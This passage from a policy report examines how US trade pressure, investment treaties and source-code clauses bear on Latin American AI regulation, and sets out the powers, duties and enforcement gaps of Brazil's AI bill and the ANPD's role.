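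Elsewhere in Latin America, an American company could invoke agreements such as the 1991 investment treaty with Argentina or the trade agreements with Chile, Colombia and Peru. It would first have to show that it had an investment in the country. These treaties define "investment" broadly enough that it can include shares, contracts, licences and intellectual property, but tribunals usually look for money committed in the host country for some time and at some risk. In *Apotex v. United States* (2013), a Canadian drug maker had spent heavily on getting American approval for pills it made in Canada. The tribunal held that it was an exporter with no investment in the United States.

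A developer that serves Chilean customers from computers in California looks much like Apotex. It would have a better case that it had invested in Chile if it had a data centre or a substantial subsidiary there. The question arose in Colombia, where the competition authority ordered Uber to stop its ride service in December 2019. Uber notified the government that it might bring a claim under Colombia's trade agreement with the United States. A Bogotá court overturned the order in 2020, so no tribunal had to decide what Uber had invested.

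The developer would also have to show that the government had treated it unfairly. Argentina had made a specific promise about tariffs and broken it. Few governments have promised an AI company that safety rules will stay the same, though one could do so in a contract to attract a data centre. Without such a promise, a general rule is easier to defend. Philip Morris sued Uruguay over large health warnings on cigarette packets and lost in 2016, partly because Uruguay had never promised to leave its tobacco laws unchanged. The tribunal ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

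### Washington investigates Brazil

Brazil's lack of investment treaties does not protect it from tariffs. Under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, a single office, the US Trade Representative, can investigate another country's policies, decide whether they are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce, and, if so, set tariffs on that country's exports.

On 15 July 2025, at President Trump's direction, USTR (2025) opened a case against Brazil that covered six subjects, including digital trade, ethanol and deforestation. On digital trade, it complained that Brazil's Supreme Court had voted to make social networks liable for illegal posts. It also objected to secret court orders to remove posts and accounts, fines on companies that refused, limits on sending personal data abroad, and Pix, the central bank's free payment system.

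That summer Trump also put a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing the court orders to social networks and the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The US Treasury froze any American assets of Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who had blocked X, and lifted the sanction that December. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariff because emergency powers did not authorise it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026). The Section 301 investigation, which rested on a different law, continued.

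In its determination of 1 June 2026, USTR (2026) upheld the complaints about court orders and payments. Brazilian judges had ordered American companies to suspend the profiles of US residents, sometimes worldwide, and had forbidden the companies to tell the people affected. The judges had also fined companies, restricted their access to assets and, in at least one case, shut down a whole site.

In *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301*, the Government of Brazil (2026) replied that its laws apply equally to Brazilian and foreign companies, and that obeying local courts is a normal part of doing business abroad. It argued that American platforms appear in the best-known disputes because they are the most visible companies in the sector. It also noted that USTR had declined to make findings on the Supreme Court's liability ruling and on data transfers.

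Brazil's argument is convincing for orders that affect only what people see in Brazil. It is weaker for worldwide suspensions, since a judge in Brasília who removes an American's profile everywhere is also deciding what people in Ohio can read. An AI regulator could face the same objection if it ordered a developer to retrain a model that serves every country. Ordering a filter for users in Brazil would give Washington less reason to object.

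On 15 July 2026, the United States announced a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods, effective a week later. It exempted coffee, beef and some orange products. The announcement quoted the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who gave the treatment of technology companies as his first example and said he remained open to talks (USTR, 2026).

USTR set a single rate for all six subjects, so it is impossible to calculate how much of Brazil's tariff is due to its digital policies. Another tariff, of 12.5 percent, followed on 24 July. It was unrelated to technology and applied to dozens of economies that Washington accused of failing to enforce bans on forced labour. Brazil said it would use its reciprocity law and take the second tariff to the World Trade Organization, according to Xinhua's *Brazil rejects new U.S. tariffs, to take action at WTO* (2026).

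### The platform competition bill

In September 2025, two months after the investigation began, the Brazilian government sent Congress Bill 4675/2025 on competition in digital markets. The bill would let Cade, the competition authority, impose special obligations on the largest digital companies without first proving that they had broken the law. The original text allowed fines of up to 20 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Rio Times' *White House Targets Brazil Over Pix, Blusinhas Tax and Social Media* (2026). The same article reports that USTR, in its yearly list of trade barriers published in March 2026, warned that the bill would affect American companies disproportionately.

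On 23 July 2026, the day after the 25 percent tariff took effect, 20 members of the US Congress asked Greer to raise the bill in any trade talks with Brazil. In their letter (Office of Rep. Adrian Smith, 2026), they called the bill a copy of the European Union's Digital Markets Act and said it would let foreign officials dictate changes to American companies' business models.

Accounts of what happened next differ. On 3 August, Silva (2026) reported in *Brazil Narrows Big Tech Bill, Cuts Who It Covers* that the government had narrowed the bill and that the vote had been delayed. Less than two hours later, Silva (2026) wrote in *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* that the government had paused the bill because of American tariff threats, opposition manoeuvres and industry lobbying.

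The bill came back after the October elections. According to *House to vote on Big Tech rules* (Ribeiro, 2026), its sponsor in the Chamber was still negotiating on 17 November with the large bloc of centrist parties whose votes he needed. The Chamber passed it on 3 December and sent it to the Senate.

The approved text still covers the companies Washington wanted to protect. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* says that practically all the big technology companies, including Google's owner Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, exceed the threshold of R$50 billion in worldwide revenue. The text also sets a threshold of R$5 billion for revenue in Brazil. To bring a company under the special rules, Cade must also find that its group controls access to a digital ecosystem and has all six further characteristics, such as market power from network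 effects, businesses that depend on it, and control over large amounts of data. A company that lacks any one of these can avoid the special rules, so its lawyers have many points they can contest.

American pressure did not stop the bill in the Chamber. It may have delayed the vote and helped to narrow the text, but the opposition and the companies wanted the same changes, and the sponsor needed votes from parties with their own demands. The Senate can still reject or amend the bill.

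### Did the pressure delay the AI bill?

Washington's documented complaints contain little about AI, and neither the subjects of the Section 301 case nor its published findings include AI regulation. The clearest link comes from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. In comments to USTR dated 1 July 2026, it listed "burdensome AI regulation" among Brazil's digital trade barriers (CCIA, 2026). CCIA acknowledged that the determination had not addressed such regulation and asked USTR to keep raising it with Brazil.

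The AI bill was still in the Chamber in November 2026. American pressure may have delayed it, but this is an inference. The inference is reasonable because deputies had seen a 25 percent tariff justified partly by the treatment of American technology companies, and could expect an AI law to prompt another complaint. However, the bill had already been in the Chamber for about four months when the investigation began. Brazilian companies also objected to parts of the bill, and 2026 was an election year.

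The Chamber passed the platform bill even though American officials and legislators attacked it by name, which is another reason for doubt. Tariff threats did not stop that bill, so they are unlikely to be the only thing that held up a bill the determination never mentioned. Better evidence of their effect would be a minister's letter or a deputy's account that gave the tariffs as the reason for a particular delay or amendment.

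### Clauses about source code

A treaty can also limit what a regulator may ask for. Software companies fear that a government that demands their source code, the program text their engineers write, will pass it to a local competitor. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, therefore bars each country from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling or using software from another member.

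The agreement makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to preserve its code and hand it over for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. If a Mexican agency suspected that a chatbot's developer had disabled a safety filter, it could demand the filter's code. But a rule requiring every developer to deposit its code before selling in Mexico would probably break the agreement. An agency that wants to find problems before they cause harm may struggle to tie its request to a specific investigation.

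It is also unclear how much of an AI model the clause covers. The programs that train and run a model are source code, but engineers don't write its weights. A developer might argue that the weights express an algorithm, and a regulator could reply that the treaty protects algorithms only when they are expressed in source code. The clause doesn't stop a regulator from testing a model through its public service, and requests for test results or incident reports don't normally require the developer to disclose code.

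| Country | Can an American investor use treaty arbitration? | Source-code clause in an agreement with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | None |
| Chile, Colombia, Peru | Yes, under trade agreements | None in those agreements |
| Mexico | Yes, but usually on narrow grounds and after trying the local courts | Yes, with the exception for regulators |
| Argentina | Yes, under the 1991 treaty | Not mentioned in the November 2025 summary of its new trade deal |

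Chile, Peru and Mexico also accepted a source-code clause in the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement. The clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It does not protect American developers because the United States is not a member of the agreement.

Since 2025 the Trump administration has negotiated a new kind of deal, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, in which countries make concessions in return for lower tariffs. In November 2025 it announced terms with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. Argentina's commitments included accepting the United States as a safe destination for personal data and not discriminating against American digital services. The announcement did not mention source code, but it was a summary and may have left out clauses that matter to regulators.

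USTR (2026) said in March that commitments in these agreements were removing long-standing trade barriers. *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), an article from the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that the United States used tariff threats to get countries to give up policies on its list of trade barriers. Both describe much the same bargain. If Brazil negotiated such a deal to remove the 25 percent tariff, the United States could ask for a source-code clause or changes to the platform bill.

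A clause like this is hard to undo, even if the government that asked for it changes its mind. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for source-code rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate its own technology companies, but the clause in the US agreement with Mexico and Canada stayed in force.

### Losing access to the models

Regulators may also fear that a developer or its government will cut off the supply of AI, which can happen quickly. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Reports suggested that someone had found a way past the models' safeguards and exposed their ability to attack computers.

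Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Anthropic restored international access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Mythos remained largely limited to approved American institutions.

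The order affected countries with strict AI laws and countries with none, and Washington did not issue it to punish a foreign regulator. It shows that a government can switch off a model abroad within days, but not that it would do so over a Brazilian safety rule. Still, a minister who has seen this happen may take a vague threat more seriously. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis.

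Developers can also hold products back for commercial or legal reasons. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its new AI features in the European Union because of the Digital Markets Act. It launched the features in the EU the following spring, while the law was still in force.

A country can protect itself by using several suppliers and keeping copies of open-weight models, which nobody abroad can switch off. But the substitute may be weaker. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested how well Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, could attack a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A bank that used Kimi K3 to look for weaknesses in its own defences might miss some that an attacker with a closed model would find. China could also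 restrict what its companies publish in future.

A developer that cut off a market as large as Brazil would lose many customers to competitors, so the threat of being cut off is more serious for a small country.

### Does the pressure work?

Pressure from abroad can deter a government even if it seldom leads to sanctions. Suppose an AI rule has a 1 percent chance of provoking a tariff that would cost Brazilian exporters R$5 billion a year. The expected cost is R$50 million a year, equal to the largest fine the data protection law allows for one infraction. The regulator would pay none of it, but the exporters would complain to ministers, while the people the rule protects may not know it exists. Ministers can delay the rule or cut the agency's budget.

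Some governments have dropped or delayed measures under this pressure. Canada cancelled its tax on large digital companies in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. New Zealand announced plain packaging for cigarettes in 2013 but said it would wait for the result of legal challenges to Australia's similar law. Its parliament passed the law in September 2016, nine months after Australia defeated Philip Morris's arbitration claim. Branded packets stayed on sale in New Zealand for years, even though the country had lost no case of its own.

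Brazil kept regulating throughout the American investigation. It passed its law on children's online safety in September 2025, ordered X to stop Grok from making sexualised images in February 2026, and gave the ANPD new powers by decree that May. The platform bill passed the Chamber in December, when the 25 percent tariff was already in force. Uruguay also kept its cigarette warnings during six years of arbitration, and Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay its lawyers.

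These examples suggest that a large country can usually go ahead with regulation if it accepts some delay and a narrower law. Brazil has a big market and exports to many countries. The same tariff would hurt El Salvador or Guatemala much more, because they depend far more on American buyers. The examples can't show how often pressure succeeds, because they leave out rules that officials never proposed.

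## The powers Brazil's AI bill would create

Brazil's AI bill would let regulators require companies to assess their AI systems, report serious failures and, in the worst cases, stop offering a product. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, using a draft by a commission of jurists, and the Senate passed a revised version on 10 December 2024. That version has 80 articles (Senado Federal, 2024), and the Chamber of Deputies can still change any of them.

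### Whom the bill covers

Article 4 distinguishes developers and deployers from distributors, which pass a system on for others to use. These roles apply whether the product is free or paid, and one company can have several. Article 1 exempts private non-commercial use, national defence, and research and testing before a product goes on the market. A developer could therefore run a powerful model internally without any obligations under the bill, unless it tested the model in real conditions.

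The bill does not specify when it applies to companies abroad. Article 2 refers only to the development, deployment and use of AI in Brazil. A Californian company that sells API access to a bank in São Paulo is supplying AI in Brazil, so a court would probably apply the law to it. But the company could argue that Brazil cannot regulate the training and testing it did in California. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, leaves less room for this argument because it expressly covers foreign companies. The bill also lacks South Korea's requirement that large foreign developers appoint a local representative.

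### Banned and high-risk uses

Most of the bill consists of use duties. Article 13 bans uses that carry "excessive risk". A company may not, for example, offer AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, predicts from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime, or helps to produce sexual material involving children. The article restricts live facial recognition in public places to certain police purposes. It also bans autonomous weapons, although Article 1 exempts systems made solely for national defence.

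Developers must take measures to stop people using their systems for these purposes. This is a model duty. If it had been in force when users asked Grok for sexualised images of children, the ANPD could have required Grok's developer to show what it had done to prevent such images. Fake nudes of adults are not on the list, though one of the May 2026 decrees prohibits them.

Article 14 lists 12 high-risk areas, including hiring, university admissions, access to essential services, medical diagnosis and the control of power and water networks. Several apply only where there is a significant risk to people. A system also does not count as high-risk if it does a narrow procedural task or has no influence on the decision. Under Article 6, people affected by a high-risk system can demand an explanation, challenge the result and ask for a human to review it.

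The company usually makes the first judgment about its system's risk class. A mid-2024 draft required developers and deployers to assess every system before using or selling it, according to CGI.br (2024), the committee that coordinates internet policy in Brazil. The approved Article 12 makes this assessment optional, using the word "may", and treats it as good practice. The ANPD can overrule a company's classification after hearing from the company, but only if it knows the system exists.

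### Duties for general-purpose models

Articles 29 to 33 cover general-purpose and generative models. Every developer of such a model must assess its risk level before release. If the model has "systemic risk", the developer must also:

- describe the model and write technical documentation and instructions for those who use it;
- document its tests for reasonably foreseeable risks, and any risks it could not reduce;
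- train only on lawfully collected data and publish a summary of that data;
- limit the energy and other resources the system uses.

These duties apply equally to a model offered through an API and to one whose weights anyone can download. The ANPD and the other regulators can simplify or waive the duties according to the risk.

Much depends on the definition of systemic risk, which covers potential harm with a significant impact on fundamental rights. The EU presumes systemic risk above a certain amount of training computation, but Brazil's definition sets no such threshold. A developer could conclude that its model has no systemic risk and skip the rest of the list. The ANPD could disagree, but it would have to make its case separately for each model. At a Chamber hearing in July 2025, Batista proposed adding three more concepts to the definitions (*Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, 2025).

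The duties also consist mostly of paperwork. A developer has to document its tests, but no article specifies which tests it must run, such as one for whether the model can help someone attack a power station. The developer doesn't have to send its documents to the ANPD without being asked, or let outsiders test the model before release.

### What regulators would see

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its developer or deployer would have to write an algorithmic impact assessment, setting out the risks and benefits to people's rights and what the company has done about the risks. The developer would have to share the assessment with the regulator of the sector concerned. The conclusions would be public, except for trade secrets, and the ANPD would keep them in an open database.

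Article 42 requires companies to report serious incidents, including danger to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure and serious violations of rights, but the duty starts only when the sector's regulator has set a deadline and defined what counts as serious. If the health regulator took one year to write its rule and the electricity regulator took three, hospitals would have to report serious incidents two years before power companies did.

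Sector regulators can audit high-risk systems and systems that produce significant legal effects, or order others to audit them. Only Cade, the competition agency, has an express power to demand a developer's training data, and it can use that power only for high-risk systems in a case with concrete evidence of an offence against competition. The ANPD can ask public bodies for details of the data behind their AI at any time. No article expressly lets the ANPD demand a private developer's weights, internal test results or staff interviews.

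### Fines and suspensions

The largest fine would be 2 percent of the group's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation, which is about the same as under the LGPD. One objection in the Chamber was that a global company could absorb R$50 million while a Brazilian start-up could not. The percentage limit addresses most of this objection, since a start-up with R$5 million in revenue would pay at most R$100,000.

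Article 50 would also let regulators suspend the development, supply or operation of an AI system, in whole or in part, temporarily or permanently. The ANPD could then act against an AI product, whereas the LGPD lets it stop only the processing of personal data. It could also take preventive measures before a case ends if waiting might cause irreparable harm. A company could still ignore the order, and the bill gives the ANPD no express power to make internet providers block the service.

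The penalties would start about 18 months after some of the duties. Article 80 brings the bans and the general-purpose duties into force 180 days after publication, but Article 50, which contains the penalties and the preventive measures, would take effect only after 730 days. If the law were published on 1 March 2027, a developer would have to document its model's risks from the end of August 2027, but no regulator could fine it under this law until the end of February 2029. The ANPD could use its existing powers in the meantime, but only for conduct that other laws or the 2026 decrees cover.

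### A foreign model in a Brazilian hospital

Suppose a private hospital in Recife pays a Californian developer for API access and builds a tool that reads patients' records and suggests diagnoses. Doctors make the final decision, but the suggestions influence them, so the tool is probably high-risk. If it only typed up doctors' notes, it would probably not be high-risk.

The hospital is the deployer. It is also a developer under the bill, because it built the tool for use in its own service. The Californian company is the developer of the underlying model.

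| Who | What they owe | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Californian developer | An assessment of the model's risks and, if they are systemic, records of its tests and remaining risks | Nobody automatically |
| Californian developer | A summary of the training data, if the risks are systemic | The public |
| Californian developer | The information and technical help the hospital needs to meet its own duties | The hospital |
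| Hospital | Tests, logs of the tool's results and records of how doctors supervise it | Nobody automatically, but an auditor can check them |
| Hospital | An impact assessment before first use, with regular updates | The health regulator; the public gets the conclusions |
| Hospital | An explanation, a way to object and a human review | Patients |
| Both | A warning about any serious risk they discover later | The health regulator and each other |

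The developer then updates its model, and the tool starts to miss early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in elderly patients. A doctor notices the problem, and the hospital must immediately tell the developer and the health regulator, presumably Anvisa, which already approves medicines and medical devices. Anvisa can audit the tool and order the hospital to limit the harm, for instance by switching the tool off.

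To find the cause, the hospital needs to know what the developer changed. The bill obliges the developer to cooperate but protects its trade secrets, so the developer could confirm that it had updated the model and still refuse to show its tests of the new version. A patient who sued might do better, because Article 37 lets a judge shift the burden of proof when the way an AI system works makes a victim's case too hard to prove. The hospital or the developer would then have to produce evidence in its defence.

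The ANPD could order an impact assessment if the hospital had wrongly treated the tool as low-risk, and could join Anvisa in an investigation. It could use the LGPD if someone had mishandled patients' data. Its best argument against the Californian company would be Article 47, which gives it full powers to regulate, supervise and punish in any economic activity that has no regulator. No Brazilian agency regulates the building of AI models, so if that counts as such an activity, the ANPD could demand the developer's records, fine it and suspend the model's supply in Brazil.

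The developer could reply that Article 47 does not apply because the failure happened in health care, which does have a regulator. A court might have to settle this before the ANPD received any documents. Suspending the model would also cut off its other Brazilian customers, so the ANPD would probably try something narrower first.

If the hospital had downloaded an open-weight Chinese model and trained it further on its own records, it would have more of the duties itself. Article 18 treats a deployer that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, as a developer. The Chinese company would still have its general-purpose duties, but Brazil could not enforce them in practice if the company had no business there.

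### One coordinator and many regulators

Anvisa has a role in this example because the bill divides AI oversight among existing agencies. The National System of AI Regulation and Governance, or SIA, would bring together the ANPD and sector regulators. The central bank would supervise a bank's credit scoring, Anatel a telephone company's AI, and Anvisa the hospital's tool. The ANPD would supervise a clothing shop's use of AI to choose staff, because no agency regulates clothing shops.

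The ANPD would write the general rules, such as the contents of an impact assessment, and publish the combined list of high-risk systems. The sector regulators would write the detailed rules, and their view would prevail on technical matters in their own markets. None would be subordinate to the ANPD. When a bank's app sells insurance, the central bank, the insurance regulator and the ANPD might all have an interest, and the bill lets them divide the work by agreement.

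In mid-2024, senators dropped an earlier plan for a central authority to enforce the law, according to Zanatta and Rielli's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024). Businesses in several industries had wanted to avoid concentrating power in a new state agency. The June draft still let the government choose the lead regulator, according to Covington's *Key Vote Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). The ANPD wanted to be the lead regulator and had sent senators its own proposals in May. The approved text names it as coordinator.

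The Chamber reopened the question in 2025. Some speakers at its hearings wanted a new agency, because extra duties could overload the ANPD and its powers might overlap with those of other regulators. Others thought it cheaper and legally safer to use existing agencies. The concern about workload was reasonable, since the ANPD was already short of staff. But a new agency would have had to recruit from the same small pool of candidates, and would have started with no cases or procedures.

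Dividing the work makes sense for use duties, because Anvisa, for example, knows far more about hospitals than the ANPD does. The division works less well for model duties, because one frontier model may be behind products in all 12 high-risk areas. Each sector regulator would see only the failures in its own sector and might blame them on one company's product. Somebody has to combine the reports and question the developer. The ANPD is the obvious candidate under the bill, but companies would send their incident reports to the sector regulators, and no article requires those regulators to forward them.

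### Why the government sent a second bill

Brazil's constitution allows only the president to propose a law that creates or reorganises federal executive bodies. A senator proposed the Senate's bill, so a company could ask a court to strike out the chapter on the SIA. The Supreme Court has held that a president cannot fix this defect by signing the law. Perhaps for this reason, Article 45 only authorises the government to set up the system, but Articles 53 and 54 themselves create two new committees.

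On 8 December 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill to establish the SIA. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), prepared for the IAB, an institute of Brazilian lawyers, reproduces the bill and a memorandum from three ministers. In the memorandum, the ministers do not mention the constitutional rule and explain only that the executive needed to propose how it would organise itself for the work. The bill also changes who would direct the regulators and what they could do.

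| Subject | Senate's bill | Government's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Policy direction | The ANPD coordinates, with two committees to advise | A council of the heads of up to five ministries and the ANPD approves guidelines for the regulators |
| ANPD's own territory | AI systems in economic activities that have no regulator | AI models and applications in economic and social activities that have no regulator |
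| Audits | An express power for sector regulators | The same power for sector regulators and, in its own territory, for the ANPD |
| Joint investigations | High-risk systems | Any model or application, on well-founded suspicion |
| Qualified professional | No rule | Sector regulators may require one before a high-risk system goes on the market |

The references to models would help the ANPD in the hospital case, because a developer would find it harder to claim that only the hospital's product was open to investigation. The ANPD and the sector regulators could also designate a general-purpose model as having "material relevance", but the government's bill does not define the term or attach any duty to it. The audit power covers only high-risk applications and those with significant legal effects, so a developer could object to an audit of the model itself.

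The new council, the CBIA, is a risk to the ANPD's independence. Ministers would not decide individual cases, but they would approve the strategy the ANPD has to carry out, and the agency would have one seat against as many as five. The regulators would also have to follow the council's guidelines when they exempt companies from duties. A government keen to attract data centres could use a general guideline to recommend lighter rules for the companies that build them. But elected ministers arguably should set the general policy, and the council has to consult the regulators first, though it need not follow their advice.

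Neither bill works well alone. The government's bill gives regulators powers to enforce duties on companies but contains almost none of those duties. The duties are in the Senate's bill, whose chapter on who enforces them is vulnerable.

### Who spoke at the Chamber's hearings

A special committee of the Chamber held twelve public hearings between May and September 2025. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) classifies the speakers at the last eleven; the first only settled the committee's work plan. On average, 33.1 percent of speakers came from the private sector, 27.7 percent from government and 21.6 percent from civil society. The paper's summary lists technical and scientific experts at 15 percent, but its figures for the eleven hearings average 17.6 percent, which brings the four groups' total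 to 100.

The mix of speakers varied by subject. The hearing on how to organise AI oversight had no academics, and 57 percent of its speakers came from government. At the hearing on competitiveness, two thirds of the speakers came from companies and the rest from government. At the second hearing on copyright, 80 percent came from civil society. Rodrigues and colleagues did not check whether every group listed as civil society was independent of business, so the percentages may understate how well companies were represented.

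None of the hearings focused on the dangerous abilities of frontier models, and the two on generative AI were about copyright. One idea relevant to frontier models was to regulate the "engine" separately from the "car", with one set of rules for the underlying model and another for each product built on it. The Senate's bill already does some of this, but its duties for the underlying model are much lighter.

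Speakers on health proposed a stricter rule, under which hospitals could use AI only after formal proof that it works in patients, with continuous monitoring afterwards. The hospital in the Recife example, which has to assess and test its tool, would then also have needed a clinical trial. This would make a failure less likely, but it would also delay useful tools, and a trial of one version of a model might be of little use in judging the next.

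### Too strict or too weak?

Industry has objected to the bill since it was first introduced. A note published by ABES (2023), the association of Brazilian software companies, warned that the original text would make Brazil's rules among the strictest in the world and drive away research. The news site Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were resisting the bill before the Senate vote. *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), a comparison by the research institute ITS Rio, counts 68 obligations in the Senate's text, more than in the EU AI Act.

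The number of obligations is a poor measure of what they cost. One duty to run an impact assessment may cost more than ten duties to publish a notice, and some of the 68 apply only to public bodies. Still, a small firm may find it expensive just to work out which obligations apply to it. The bill requires regulators to set easier criteria for small companies and start-ups, but until they do, those companies can't know how much they will have to spend.

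Civil society groups complained that senators had conceded too much. Zanatta and Rielli, whose organisation Data Privacy Brasil helped with the original draft, report that Eduardo Gomes, the senator who prepared the text for a vote, removed protections for workers at the CNI's request, including provisions on mass layoffs. According to Brasil de Fato, Gomes cut further passages in December 2024 to get the government and the opposition to agree during a dispute over rules against disinformation. Article 77 now leaves the regulation of AI used to moderate and recommend online content to a separate law.

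The companies failed to get some of the changes they wanted. Zanatta and Rielli say that regulators kept the power to add to the high-risk list despite pressure to weaken it. Senado Federal reports that Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed giving industry confederations three seats in the SIA. The approved text does not include these seats. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) later asked the Chamber to define vulnerable groups, following the EU's approach, because their members may be less able to recognise manipulation or contest an unfair decision.

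The change from "must" to "may" in Article 12 probably matters more for overseeing frontier models than most of these concessions, because a regulator that does not receive a company's self-assessment has to find misclassified systems itself.

### Payment for training data

The bill would also make developers pay for the books, songs and articles they train on. Article 62 requires them to publish a summary of the protected works they used, Article 64 lets owners refuse this use, and Article 65 entitles owners to payment, negotiated individually or collectively. Universities, libraries and similar institutions could use the works for non-commercial research without paying. Foreign owners would be paid only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent rights.

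Senator Marcos Rogério tried to remove the copyright rules, arguing that they were too complex for a general AI law. Gomes rejected the amendment. Musicians and actors, including Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres, had signed a letter to the senators. At the Chamber's hearings, cultural groups and publishers defended payment for training. Most technology companies said they could not license so many works in advance and proposed letting owners opt out electronically or basing payment on what a model produces.

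The Rio Times reports that industry groups also warn that developers would train their models abroad and sell only the finished products in Brazil. Supporters of paying for creative work reply that the R$23 billion the government has set aside for AI will be wasted if companies can take that work for free.

The bill leaves open whether the law would reach training done abroad. The warning is strongest if it does not, because a Brazilian start-up would have to pay for its training data while a Californian competitor selling in the same market would not. If the law does reach foreign training, Brazilian authors would have a claim against the Californian company too, but the ANPD would have to check a published summary against data it has never seen.

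### Sovereignty

Many speakers at the hearings worried that Brazil depends on foreign computers and models. Some wanted national clouds and data centres. Others feared that this would isolate the country, and asked for a rule that presumes a company compliant if it follows international standards. In *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, Lucena (2025), president of the Recife technology park Porto Digital, called the concentration of undersea cables and data centres in São Paulo and Fortaleza a national security problem. He proposed limiting incentives to regions with less infrastructure, which would include his own.

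Brazil could inspect a data centre in Recife, but the inspection would not show how a foreign company trained the model running there. The government's bill has a clause that is more useful for oversight, which allows public bodies to support infrastructure for evaluating the safety of AI models, but it commits no money to this.

### The wait in the Chamber

The Senate passed the bill in a symbolic vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* reports that Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão spoke against it. The Senate sent the text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record.

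On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his version (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). Motta also wanted to reach an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Seeking agreement was sensible because any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate, which can reject them, but it also gave opponents in either house a way to delay the bill.

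In late August, during the election campaign, Ribeiro was still rapporteur and described AI as an opportunity that Brazil "cannot miss" (PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026)). The Chamber did not vote on the bill before the October elections, and the bill was still there in November.

### Would the bill give the ANPD what it needs?

If Congress passed the Senate's text unchanged, the ANPD's legal reach would grow most. The agency could act on risks unrelated to personal data, such as a model that helps hackers, and could suspend a product. It would still have to rely on other laws to find someone in Brazil to receive its orders. The Chamber could fix this with one article that applied the law to any AI offered to people in Brazil and required large foreign developers to have a representative there.

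The ANPD would also get more information, mainly about high-risk uses. Deployers' assessments and incident reports would show where AI had failed in Brazilian hospitals, banks and schools. The agency would also have a summary of the model's training data and could ask for the developer's test records, though its right to do so is open to dispute. Most of this depends on rules that the ANPD and the sector regulators have yet to write. They would have to hold a public consultation and study the likely effects before changing the high-risk list or setting the procedure for penalties.

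Whether the ANPD would have enough skilled staff depends mostly on future budgets. Article 74 gives the government two years to provide the agency with the "necessary" resources, but it specifies no amount and creates no levy on AI companies. The bill's main duties would also start after two years, so if the money arrived at the deadline, the agency would begin hiring when it should already be reading impact assessments.

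The bill describes the coordinator as having technical and decision-making autonomy, which the ANPD already has by law. The bill would put the agency's AI powers in a statute, so a president could no longer remove them by revoking a decree. The agency's budget would remain as exposed as it is now, and the government's bill would also make it follow guidelines from a council on which ministers could outnumber it five to one.

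## Relying on other regulators and on companies already supervised

An agency that cannot reach a developer, or has nobody to test the developer's models, can use a foreign authority's tests or decisions when making its own decisions. Regulators call this reliance. The agency can also order the local bank or hospital that uses the model to get answers from the developer.

### How a foreign phone gets approved

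Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator, leaves testing to laboratories and the private certification bodies it designates, so it does not have to visit a factory in Shenzhen to approve a phone made there. The manufacturer or its Brazilian representative hires a certification body, which decides which tests apply. If samples of the phone pass, the certification body issues a certificate, and Anatel checks the file before granting approval.

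One test measures how much radio energy the user's head absorbs, which Anatel limits to 2 watts per kilogram. The laboratory doesn't have to judge whether that limit is right, and two competent laboratories should get nearly the same result.

The manufacturer pays for the tests, so Anatel needs few test engineers. But the manufacturer also chooses the certification body, which gives that body a reason to be lenient with a good customer. Anatel can withdraw a body's designation, and its checks on products on sale may catch a phone that differs from the approved sample.

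### How medicines agencies use each other's work

Judging a new drug takes more skill than measuring a phone, because someone has to read the clinical trials and weigh benefits against side effects. Since 2022, Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, has had general rules that let it shorten its review by using the assessment of an equivalent foreign authority, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The company has to show that the product is essentially the same and supply the foreign authority's report, but Anvisa still makes the decision.

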